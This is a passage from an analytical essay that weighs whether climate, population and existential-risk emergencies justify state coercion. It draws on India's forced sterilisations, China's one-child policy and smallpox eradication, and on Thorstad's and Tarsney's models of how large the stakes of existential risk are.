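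Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, responds with a hypothetical case. Scientists discover that an asteroid will very probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and that only large international efforts, begun now and continued for decades, can prevent a catastrophe. Mittiga thinks this would plainly be an emergency, even though the danger is neither sudden nor brief.

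The example shows that a slow danger can be an emergency in the everyday sense, but not that governments would need to bypass their legislatures, which would have several decades to pass laws. The case is harder when a majority understands the danger and still votes to do nothing. Lazar and Wallace would leave the decision with the voters. Mittiga can reply that the vote endangers children and the outvoted minority, to whom the government also owes protection.

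Mittiga overstates the urgency behind his argument that ordinary politics may be too slow. In both articles he writes that a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C requires an 80% cut in global emissions by 2030, and he attributes the figure to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel's 2018 report gave a cut in carbon dioxide of about 45% from 2010 levels, which is still very steep but far smaller.

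Lazar and Wallace also argue that no single state could claim authoritarian rule was necessary unless the other main emitters acted too, because the climate depends on the whole world's emissions. This objection is harder to answer. Countries are in the position of Hardin's herders, and a dictator can force only his own citizens to emit less. Mittiga reports that China, the United States and India together produce 42.6% of global emissions, so even a perfectly obedient population in a medium-sized country would gain little safety from its sacrifice. Bostrom wanted global governance for such problems, but most eco-authoritarians have concentrated on power within states.

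Each side also overstates its case against the other. Lazar and Wallace read a line about policies to limit reproduction in Mittiga's later book as hinting at China's coercive population control. He replied that he meant contraception, tax incentives and better opportunities for women. He also denied claiming that autocracies had succeeded where democracies had failed. But his 2021 article contrasts the failures of wealthy democracies with authoritarian regimes that "have been successful in implementing stringent climate policies", before setting aside the question of which system works better. In *A Reply to Our Critics*, Lazar and Wallace reject the charge that eco-authoritarianism is a straw man, and the label does fit Shearman and Smith well, though it fits Mittiga poorly.

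Other critics think it is a mistake to blame democracy for what existing governments have done. *Eco authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy*, an essay published by ZNetwork, keeps Mittiga's two kinds of legitimacy but argues that Western states fail on climate because they are not democratic enough. Mittiga himself took a similar position in 2025, proposing disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies, ideally with members chosen by lot and with legal authority over climate policy. He conceded that some people would consider the assemblies' use of their power authoritarian.

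### How commons and autocracies have fared

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom tested Hardin's reasoning against real commons. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule dating from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official kept half of each fine he collected from offenders, which gave him a reason to watch closely. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishermen drew lots for fishing spots and then moved along the coast each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tragedy of the commons*, Ostrom won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities could manage such resources without rules imposed from above.

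Ostrom's villagers still used coercion, watching each other and punishing people who broke the rules, but they had made most of those rules themselves. Her work is therefore evidence against the need for a central power, but it supports Hardin's "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Hardin later conceded that he should have written about the *unmanaged* commons. The Alanya fishermen, however, knew one another and could see who was in the wrong place, whereas eight billion people share the atmosphere and nobody can be shut out of it. Ostrom also described commons that had failed. For the climate, she recommended efforts at many levels, from cities to international treaties.

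Even if the climate does need strong central authority, autocrats may not use it well. Dan Coby Shahar argues in *Rejecting Eco-authoritarianism, Again* (2015) that even able and benevolent rulers would probably do no better than democracies. In theory, autocrats have an advantage because they can ignore what citizens want. But according to Loftus's summary, Shahar finds that authoritarian regimes have had to choose between this independence and effective administration. They have increasingly brought citizens into the political process, and so are losing the advantage that was supposed to justify them.

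China's record gives some support to this argument. Lazar and Wallace describe local officials who switched off air-quality monitors when pollution rose, placed them in clean areas or invented data. Their superiors had set numerical targets, and residents had little power to expose the fraud. In a 2012 article on China's climate policy, Bruce Gilley similarly found that the country's authoritarian approach was better at producing policies than results.

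Comparisons across many countries don't show an authoritarian advantage either. In *National Institutions and Global Public Goods* (2009), Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer studied 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They found that democracies made stronger political commitments on climate change, such as ratifying treaties, but that the effect of democracy on emissions was ambiguous. Marina Povitkina's *The Limits of Democracy in Tackling Climate Change* (2018) covered 144 countries from 1970 to 2011. She found that more democracy was associated with lower carbon dioxide emissions only where corruption was low.

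These studies cannot establish what would happen if a particular country changed its system of government, because countries differ in wealth, industry and history too, and statistical controls remove only some of those differences. National emissions figures also exclude the pollution from making imported goods, so rich democracies that buy their steel and electronics abroad look cleaner than they are.

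Lazar and Wallace conclude from this literature that democracies do better, especially those with little corruption. Mittiga concludes that neither system has a clear advantage and that corruption or economic development matters more. Other work gives both sides reason for caution. *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change* (2024) reports a notable gap in research on climate politics in authoritarian countries, though these countries produce a growing share of emissions. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) argues that regime type is not the main constraint, since businesses that profit from carbon can capture policy in both democracies and autocracies. Darian-Smith (2022) observes that many leaders who are weakening environmental protection are also weakening democratic institutions.

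Even Mittiga's more cautious reading defeats the case for authoritarian rule at present. His own conditions require that emergency powers be necessary and have a reasonable chance of success. If autocracies perform no better than democracies, citizens would give up elections and free speech without any demonstrated gain in safety.

### What declaring an emergency changes

By late 2024, 2,364 jurisdictions in forty countries had declared a climate emergency, including eighteen national governments and the European Union, according to Mittiga. He treats the declarations as evidence that public authorities accept the danger as an emergency. Lazar and Wallace reply that most of the declarations have no legal substance and were not made by bodies with the power to declare a legal emergency. They compare calling something a crisis to a declaration of love, and declaring a legal emergency to signing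 a marriage contract, because only the contract changes what the law allows.

On 1 May 2019 the UK House of Commons approved a motion declaring an environment and climate emergency. The motion was not binding and gave ministers no new powers. Eight weeks later, ministers set a legally binding target of net-zero emissions by 2050 through an ordinary order under the Climate Change Act 2008, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. The motion may have added political pressure, but ministers already had the power to make this change. Mittiga wrote in 2021 that governments had rarely followed such declarations with serious action.

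A legal emergency can do much more, and the president who declares it decides its purpose. In the United States, law professor Mark Nevitt has argued that emergency powers could provide immediate authority to act on climate change. Lazar and Wallace warn that making a habit of such powers would be like leaving a loaded gun on the table for anyone with a cause. Their article appeared in January 2025. On January 20, President Trump declared a national energy emergency and told federal agencies to use their emergency powers to speed up energy projects. His order counted oil, gas and coal as energy but left out wind and solar power.

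## What happened when states coerced to avert catastrophe?

Within twelve years of Hardin's 1968 essay, China and India had both used force to limit family size, citing forecasts of hunger and poverty if birth rates did not fall. Neither government first sought the majority consent that Hardin required. In the same period, health workers in South Asia sometimes vaccinated people against smallpox by force, and they eradicated the disease.

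### India's Emergency

Foreign donors were as alarmed about India's population as Indian officials were. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. According to Indian History Collective's *The Emergency Package*, a 1970 Ford Foundation report to the Indian government considered compulsory sterilisation. The report conceded that some measures might seem "harsh or punitive", but defended them by pointing to the size of the task.

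Prime Minister Indira Gandhi gained the power to act on such ideas for an unrelated reason. In June 1975 a court convicted her of electoral malpractice, and within two weeks her government declared a state of emergency, citing internal disturbance. It jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government post, then took up sterilisation as a personal cause. The historian Ramachandra Guha, quoted in Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations*, writes that everyone considered family planning vital "if the nation hoped to survive".

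India's central government gave each state a yearly sterilisation target. *Data on Sterilization* (Ministry of Home Affairs, 2025) gives the totals collected by the Shah Commission, which investigated the Emergency after it ended. Doctors performed 2.6 million sterilisations in 1975–76, slightly more than the target of 2.5 million. The next year the target rose to 4.3 million, and doctors performed 8.1 million.

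| | Target, 1976–77 | Sterilisations | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 191% |
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 478% |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 427% |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 374% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 400,000 | 837,000 | 209% |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 93% |

Doctors sterilised 1.7 million people in September 1976 alone. The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University, equates this to the number sterilised in a normal year of the preceding decade.

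Nobody knows how many of these people consented. The member of parliament who requested the figures also asked whether official records separate voluntary operations from coerced ones, and the minister's answer gave no such breakdown. Officials often did not need physical force because they controlled other things people depended on. Some states withheld pay from teachers who brought in too few candidates, or required a sterilisation certificate for licences and housing. Police sometimes opened fire where people resisted. Live History India's *India's Experiment With Compulsory Sterilisation* puts the dead at more than a dozen in Old Delhi and more than fifty in Muzaffarnagar. The Shah Commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and 548 complaints that doctors had sterilised unmarried people.

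In March 1977 voters removed Gandhi's Congress party from national government for the first time since independence. The reference publisher EBSCO treats forced sterilisation as the decisive issue, but the number of operations cannot explain the result alone. Congress lost every seat in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, which had both more than doubled their sterilisation targets, yet it won 41 of 42 seats in Andhra Pradesh, which had sterilised 742,000 people against a target of 400,000. Under the new government, sterilisations fell to about half a million, by Live History India's count. The economist Ravi Gulhati wrote in *India's Population Policy* that family planning had suffered a major setback.

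India's population has since more than doubled, to over 1.4 billion, the kind of growth the campaign was supposed to prevent. The mass starvation Ehrlich predicted did not follow, because harvests grew faster than the population. Indian women had about five children each in the mid-1970s and have about two now. Most of that decline came after the Emergency, although officials kept setting sterilisation targets, mainly for women, into the 1990s.

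### China's one-child policy

China's birth limits lasted far longer and rested on a more elaborate forecast. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces that forecast to Song Jian, a leading missile scientist. Song adapted work by the Club of Rome, the group behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, and treated population as a system the state could steer like a rocket. Marketplace, describing Greenhalgh's research in 2010, reported that his computer projections "wowed" officials at key meetings.

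Song and a colleague calculated in 1980 that China's population would exceed 3 billion by 2050 if women continued to have three children each. The arithmetic was sound, but it was doubtful that fertility would stay that high. It had already fallen from almost six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, under a campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. Song nevertheless presented a drastic policy as the only way to lower it further.

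Greenhalgh argues that the prestige of defence science helped Song Jian persuade China's leaders. But they had begun to promote one-child families in 1979, before he published his projections, so he may have done more to make the policy strict and nearly universal than to start it.

Local officials enforced the limit with fines, dismissals and compulsory contraception. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors performed about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions. The next year the leadership began to allow more exceptions, and many rural couples could have a second child if their first was a girl. Many parents used ultrasound scans to identify female fetuses and abort them, and by the early 2000s there were nearly 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls.

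The Chinese government credits its birth control policies with preventing 400 million births. It originally counted from the early 1970s, so the total included almost a decade before the one-child rule. In 2015 Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong argued in *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* that most of the fall in fertility came before the policy, and that economic development would have kept fertility falling without it. In 2017 the demographer Daniel Goodkind defended a similar figure for the one-child programme alone, measured as how many more people China would have had in 2015 without it.

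The two sides disagree about how many children Chinese women would have had without the policy, which nobody can observe. Goodkind's side can point out that the 1970s campaign was itself partly coercive, so births might have rebounded if the state had relaxed its pressure. This is a fair objection to treating the earlier fall in births as proof that persuasion was enough.

Comparisons with places that never had a one-child rule support the critics. The economist Amartya Sen compared China with the Indian state of Kerala, where most women could read and health care was good. Between 1979 and 1991, fertility fell from 3.0 to 1.8 children per woman in Kerala and from 2.8 to 2.0 in China. Kerala was the only large Indian state to miss its sterilisation target in 1976–77. In Thailand, which relied on voluntary family planning, the rate fell from between five and six in 1970 to about two in 1990.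 Neither place is a perfect match for China, but both show that family size in a poor society could fall to a low level within a generation without legal limits on births.

Events after the policy ended also count against the largest estimates. China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, according to Law & Liberty's *Having Sown the Wind, China Will Reap the Whirlwind*. Births rose briefly and then fell by about half between 2016 and 2023. The population peaked at 1.41 billion in 2021, less than half of what Song had projected for 2050, and the government now pays couples to have children. But today's low birth rate does not prove that parents in 1980 wanted so few children, because two generations have since grown up with small families as the norm, which the policy itself may have encouraged.

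### The last cases of smallpox

The danger from smallpox was clear without a long-range forecast. The disease killed about 30% of people who caught its severe form, and India reported some 188,000 cases in 1974. By then, health workers had moved from vaccinating whole populations to finding each outbreak, isolating the patients and vaccinating everyone around them. One person who refused vaccination could spread the virus beyond that group. The case for compulsion was therefore much stronger than it was for sterilisation, because an unvaccinated man might infect his neighbour within two weeks, while an extra child adds only slightly to pressure on resources that may never become critical.

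The historian Paul Greenough found that American epidemiologists working for the World Health Organization in 1973–75 intimidated local officials and sometimes had people vaccinated against smallpox by force. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* cites his example of health officials arriving with police at a tribal family's house in Bihar in 1975. India had its last case that May, and the world's last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

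Greenough accepts that coercion helped to contain outbreaks in the short run, but that doesn't show that eradication required it. According to the Nepali Times, coerced vaccination was uncommon, even in South Asia. *Multifaceted contributions*, a history of health workers in the Indian campaign, emphasises careful negotiation with communities and the hiring of local people as temporary workers. The campaign also paid rewards to people who reported cases. Force probably ended some outbreaks sooner, and each week saved mattered while the virus was spreading. But nobody compared districts that used force with similar districts that did not, so historians cannot say whether eradication without force would have failed or only taken longer.

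Resentment of the coercion may have persisted after smallpox was gone. In California Healthline's *Bodies Remember*, the medical historian Sanjoy Bhattacharya links resistance to smallpox vaccination with memories of coercive family planning. The mass sterilisations of 1976 came after India's last smallpox case, so only earlier drives could have affected the campaign. The later effects are easier to establish. *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022) connects the Emergency's sterilisations to lower vaccine uptake. If that is right, coercion based on a mistaken forecast weakened protection against disease.

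### What governments do with emergency powers

Indira Gandhi's government used powers taken for one purpose to pursue another. Researchers have tried to measure how common such abuse is. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) compiled 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115 (13%) as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break their own constitutions. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found the reverse during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies and in countries with a stronger rule of law. One possible reason is that governments bound by strict rules have more rules to break when they act quickly.

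Bjørnskov and Voigt also studied whether stronger emergency powers save lives, using data on natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. After adjusting for the number of people each disaster affected, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more power in an emergency, especially the power to suspend rights. They interpret this as cause and effect, since earthquakes and floods do not depend on politics. But the pattern was the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. If using the powers caused the extra deaths, those deaths should be concentrated where governments used them, so countries with permissive constitutions may instead be worse prepared in other ways. Still, the study does not support the belief that broad powers make a government better at rescue.

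The best-known estimate of the danger to democracy comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so a hypothetical 2% risk in an ordinary year would rise to 3.5%. The paper's first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), gave 59% for the same countries and years, so the size of the effect depends on the method of analysis.

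Causation could also run the other way, because a leader who already intends to dismantle democracy has a motive to declare an emergency. The 2019 version compared emergencies to a fever, which is both a symptom of illness and a strain on the patient. A crisis may also cause both the emergency and the democratic decline. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments are more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis, and economic crises can themselves damage democracy. Lührmann and Rooney adjust for economic development and inequality, but no adjustment can capture a leader's intentions. Turkey shows how hard it is to separate these causes. President Erdoğan had been weakening the courts and the press for years before the failed coup of 2016. After the coup attempt, his government used emergency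 powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs, as Lührmann and Rooney recount in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency* (2019).

COVID-19 partly avoids this problem, because the same danger reached almost every government at once, whatever its leader wanted. Early in 2020 Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020), at the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, judged 48 countries to be at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021), from the same institute, then tracked 144 countries until June 2021. It counted abuses such as discrimination, police brutality, measures without a time limit and restrictions on the media as violations, but not ordinary lockdowns. At some point in the period, 44 governments committed major violations, and only 13 committed no violations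 at all. The number with major violations fell from 37 in the second quarter of 2020 to 19 a year later, and the paper concluded that the worst fears had not come true.

Courts restrained some governments but not others. Judges in Malawi blocked a lockdown that bypassed the legislature, and the government largely complied with democratic standards afterwards. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele defied three rulings against arbitrary detention, and his allies later removed the judges. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* similarly reports that formally suspending treaty rights was associated with less abuse in states where democracy was not already eroding, but did not reliably protect people where it was.

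In V-Dem's data, governments that broke democratic standards in 2020 did not report lower death rates. The comparison is weak evidence, because a government that censors the press can also hide deaths, and a severe outbreak may provoke harsher measures. It also does not show whether lawful coercion, such as a temporary ban on gatherings, saved lives.

Most pandemic emergencies ended. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) counted as many as 93 in March 2020 and an average of 51 after July 2020. Other emergencies have lasted much longer. The national emergency that the United States declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in 2025. France ended its two-year emergency over terrorism in 2017, but parliament first wrote several of the powers into ordinary law, so they did not expire with the emergency.

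### An averted extinction leaves no record

None of these cases involved an existential catastrophe. Humanity had lived with smallpox for centuries, and even the famines that Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of people alive. If a government prevented extinction by force, historians would see people who had lost their liberty and a disaster that never came, just as they would if the danger had been imaginary. Historians can also only study a world that survived, whether through good policy or luck.

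The seven-step argument is especially hard to test because it needs only a very small d. If a measure fails in every one of n independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below about 3/n. Suppose that all 853 emergencies in Bjørnskov and colleagues' data had been attempts to prevent extinction, and that every one had failed. The upper limit would still be 0.35%, or about 350,000 times the 10^-8 in Bostrom's example. Likewise, if none of the 853 had led to a permanent world tyranny, the chance of the next one doing so could also be as high as 0.35%, and we could not tell from history which of the two chances was larger.

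## How large are the stakes?

If nobody can measure a cut in risk as small as 10^-8, the argument depends more heavily on N, the number of future lives the cut is supposed to protect. Bostrom's Earth-bound figure of 10^16 assumes that once humanity escapes its present dangers, it lives on for a billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that later centuries may be dangerous too, in which case preventing a catastrophe now would gain only the time until the next one.

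### Thorstad's simple model

Thorstad starts from a model used by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. Every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value follows extinction. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this century and the next with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

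v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four centuries of life if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival secures the value of this century, v, plus the expected value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The measure is therefore worth fr × v/r, or fv, whatever the initial risk. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of life whether that risk is 20% or 2%, and removing it entirely is worth only one century.

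In the terms of the seven-step argument, d is f × r and N is v/r. If a century holds ten billion lives and the risk is 20%, N is 50 billion instead of 10^16. The illustrative surveillance programme does harm equivalent to losing 80 million lives, so it breaks even if it removes 0.8% of this century's risk. A measure that killed half of humanity would have to remove 40% of that risk. An effective surveillance scheme might well meet its threshold, so the model doesn't rule out coercion, but it undermines step 6, which says that almost any cut in risk is enough.

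The one-century limit holds only if v stays constant. Thorstad also considers cases where the value of a century grows in proportion to time, its square or its cube. Cubic growth might suit a civilisation spreading through space in all directions. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.5, 4.5 or 60.5 times the value of the present century, respectively. If the risk is 0.2%, the same proportional cut is worth 50, 49,950 or 75 million times as much as the present century. Growth can therefore make the stakes astronomical again, but mainly for people who think the risk is low, which is a problem for supporters of drastic measures because they usually say it is high.

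### A time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best way to combine a high present risk with astronomical stakes is the "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. According to this hypothesis, technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself before people have learned to control that power. The risk will stay high for a few centuries and then, if humanity survives, fall to a very low level.

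Suppose that the risk is r for T centuries, including this one, and q in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by f is then worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^T] + fr(1 − r)^(T − 1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, and it is always less than v. The second term is the increase in the chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a 20% risk, measured in centuries of life, show how much the second term depends on both conditions.

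| Later risk per century (q) | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 3 | 0.1 |

None of these values is astronomical. Assuming two dangerous centuries and ten billion lives per century, the risk after that would have to fall to about one in a million per century, 200,000 times lower than 20%, to bring N back to roughly 10^16.

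Supporters of the hypothesis give several reasons to expect such a fall. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a government of a united world would look after at most twenty times as many people as each of theirs does now. Even if concern for safety grew in proportion, the increase would be far too small to produce such a fall.

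Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model explains in more detail how growth could reduce risk. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so it becomes worthwhile to move workers and research into safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology. The result also assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, but in practice each country has a reason to leave the expense to others.

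Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord attributes only a small part of the present risk to natural causes, and a spaceship could carry an engineered disease to Mars. Colonies many light years apart might be safer, but they would take millennia to build, and the table shows that a cut in risk is worth little if the danger lasts that long. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting a single body in control of all such risks.

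These objections show that the hypothesis is unproven, not that it is false. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies to Thorstad in *x risk agnosticism* that a constant, substantial risk is possible but far from certain. People should therefore give some credence to a future in which the danger passes. If somebody gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million per century, and otherwise expects a 20% risk per century for ever, they should expect about 8 × 10^13 future lives, 1,600 times as many as in the simple model. If the surveillance programme then cut the risk by one in a million, it would break even.

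Thorstad answers that people should support such probabilities with extensive argument before relying on them. That is a fair demand, but assuming that risk will stay near 20% forever also requires a strong claim about the distant future. In this example, the safe scenario contributes more than half of the expected lives unless its probability is below about six in a million. Such confidence that humanity will never become safe seems hard to justify.

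### Mistakes in the moral mathematics

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies similar reasoning to published estimates. He thinks Bostrom's example of a 10^-8 cut in risk sounds modest only because it refers to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting another ten million centuries, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million, but many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Thorstad grants that Bostrom's claim is not strictly false. The multiplication works if later centuries are safe, but people today have little control over whether they will be.

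The next mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything that a measure doesn't address. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life if $250 billion of spending on biosecurity cut the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another million years. On one of their three estimates of the biological risk, the cost was between $18 and $50. Thorstad adds a 20% risk from all causes in every century and assumes that the spending reduces biological risk only in this century. This raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. But on the highest estimate of the biological risk, his corrected cost is only $250 to $1,000, so many governments could still find the measure worth funding.

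Thorstad also objects to estimating N by multiplying the number of people the Earth could support by the number of centuries it will remain habitable. Women in most rich countries have averaged fewer than two children each for decades. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world average settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing threatens extinction. Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 is more than 300,000 times as large.

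This correction is the least secure of the three. A projection that holds fertility at 1.66 for many centuries could fail just as Song Jian's forecast for China did. The correction also gives anyone who values N a reason to raise the birth rate, possibly by force, so it does not weaken the case for every kind of coercion.

### When later events cancel the effect

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney asks how quickly unpredictable events would cancel the effect of acting now. Some of these "exogenous nullifying events" are later catastrophes that destroy the civilisation an earlier measure saved. Others would make up for an earlier extinction, such as the evolution of another intelligent species on Earth. If such events happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). Tarsney multiplies the value of each future year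 by this chance and adds up the results.

Tarsney then compares two ways of spending $1 million. Spending it on public health programmes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14. To reach that figure, he assumes that all human labour over the period could raise the chance by one percentage point, and calculates that $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour. He considers this estimate very conservative.

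If humanity begins settling other stars in a thousand years, expanding at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing existential risk is the better use of the money when nullifying events occur at a rate below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. If people stay on Earth in roughly their present numbers, the rate must be below 0.000000012 a year, or about one in a million per century. Thorstad recalculates the space settlement case by assuming that each colony takes a thousand years to mature before sending settlers five light years further, which lowers the threshold to 0.0000145 a year.

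The surveillance programme, whose harm equals 6.4 billion years of life, can replace the $1 million in Tarsney's model. At a rate of 0.000135 nullifying events a year, its expected benefit matches that harm if it raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years by one in 7,000, assuming humanity stays on Earth. If humanity settles the stars, an increase of one in 80 million is enough. Space settlement therefore makes the required increase more than 10,000 times smaller.

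Tarsney finds that small credences are enough to favour the long term. He gives space settlement a probability of one in a thousand, and adds small chances that civilisation becomes very stable, expands quickly and supports vast numbers of digital minds. On these assumptions, spending on existential risk is at least 160 billion times as valuable as spending on health. He warns that this conclusion may rest on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs, and he suspects that people should plan for thousands or millions of years ahead rather than billions or trillions.

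### Coercion that lasts as long as humanity

The calculations so far have counted coercion as a harm to people now alive. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), describe a case in which the harm is permanent. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would also reduce cultural diversity and entrench authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future is worth K when civilisation survives without that government, its expected value is 0.99K without the government and 0.95K with it. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

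Because K appears in both figures, the size of the future does not affect the choice. A government that removed the danger completely would break even only if the danger were 5%, whether the future held ten billion lives or 10^52.

Permanent measures, however, can look better than temporary ones. Suppose that a lasting panopticon reduced the risk in every century from 20% to 0.1%. In Thorstad's simple model, the value of the future would rise from 4 centuries to 999, so the panopticon would be worth having even if it destroyed 99% of the value of each century. The one-century limit does not apply here, because it covers only measures that reduce only this century's risk. Thorstad doubts that any institution founded today could control risks in the very distant future. Anyone who shares that doubt should reject this case for the panopticon, but a ruler who thought his system would last might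 accept it.

MacAskill and Assadi argue that maxipok is a good guide only if nearly all futures are either close to the best or close to worthless, a condition they call Dichotomy. Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a permanent dictator might never care about what is good. Different groups could also divide space among themselves and use their shares well or badly, so the future could have almost any value between worthless and the best. They think institutions or values are at least as likely to become locked in this century as humanity is to go extinct.

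Bostrom's defenders can object that this criticism targets a stronger rule than his. MacAskill and Assadi argue against the idea that reducing existential risk should be the sole priority of people who care equally about all times, whereas Bostrom offered a rule of thumb. He also acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is less useful if futures vary by degrees. But in 2003 he did tell utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", so the stronger reading has some basis. Even a rule of thumb could mislead in the case of a permanent government, which could make the future somewhat worse without ruining it.

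### Lives that never begin

The person-affecting view that Bostrom considered in 2003 is one way to reject step 2. Defenders of neutrality, such as Jan Narveson in 1973, reach a similar result by holding that creating more happy people is neither good nor bad. N then shrinks to the equivalent of 4 billion lives, the loss to people now alive. Extinction would also end every culture and leave human projects unfinished, but those losses do not grow with the number of possible descendants. Thorstad notes in *The scope of longtermism* that some pessimists go further and think humanity's survival may be worthless or even bad.

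Other views count new lives but put a ceiling on their total value. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a hundred billion wonderfully happy people living in peace. Intuitively, they think no better future could justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of reaching it and a 99.9% risk of extinction. If the ceiling is that low, 10^52 lives may be hardly better than 10^16. MacAskill and Assadi object that such views make present decisions depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens lived, because those lives also count towards the ceiling.

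The next table shows how far this century's risk would have to fall for the surveillance programme to break even. The rows with changing or constant risk assume ten billion lives a century.

| Assumption about the future | Lives at stake (N) | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A billion people for a billion safe years | 10^16 | 1 in 125 million |
| 20% risk for two centuries, then one in a million | 8 × 10^15 | 1 in 100 million |
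| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | 8 × 10^12 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20% risk for ten centuries, then 0.1% | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 20% risk in every century | 5 × 10^10 | 1 in 625 |
| No risk of extinction, but 1.66 children per woman | 3 × 10^10 | 1 in 375 |
| Only people now alive count | 4 × 10^9 | 1 in 50 |

If the present risk is 20%, the programme needs to remove only a tenth of it to pass even the test in the bottom row, so someone who trusts that estimate could defend the surveillance without appealing to future generations. If the present risk is 1%, no programme could pass that test, because eliminating the risk would save the equivalent of only 40 million lives, half the harm the surveillance does.

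## Can risk estimates justify force?

Anyone who counts only people now alive therefore needs to know whether the present risk is closer to 20% or to 1%. But even a correct figure wouldn't settle whether a government may use force. The government would also need to know how much a particular measure would lower the risk, and how likely it is to raise it instead. Most published estimates cover only the probability of catastrophe, which is an upper limit on d, the amount by which a measure lowers the risk.

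Suppose two ministers both put the risk of catastrophe this century at 10%. One expects a surveillance scheme to remove a tenth of that risk and add a 0.2% risk of permanent tyranny, so d, the net reduction in risk, is 0.8 percentage points. The other expects it to remove only a hundredth of the original risk and add the same risk of tyranny, so d is minus 0.1 points. Although they start from the same estimate, they disagree about whether surveillance would reduce the overall risk.

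### Where the estimates come from

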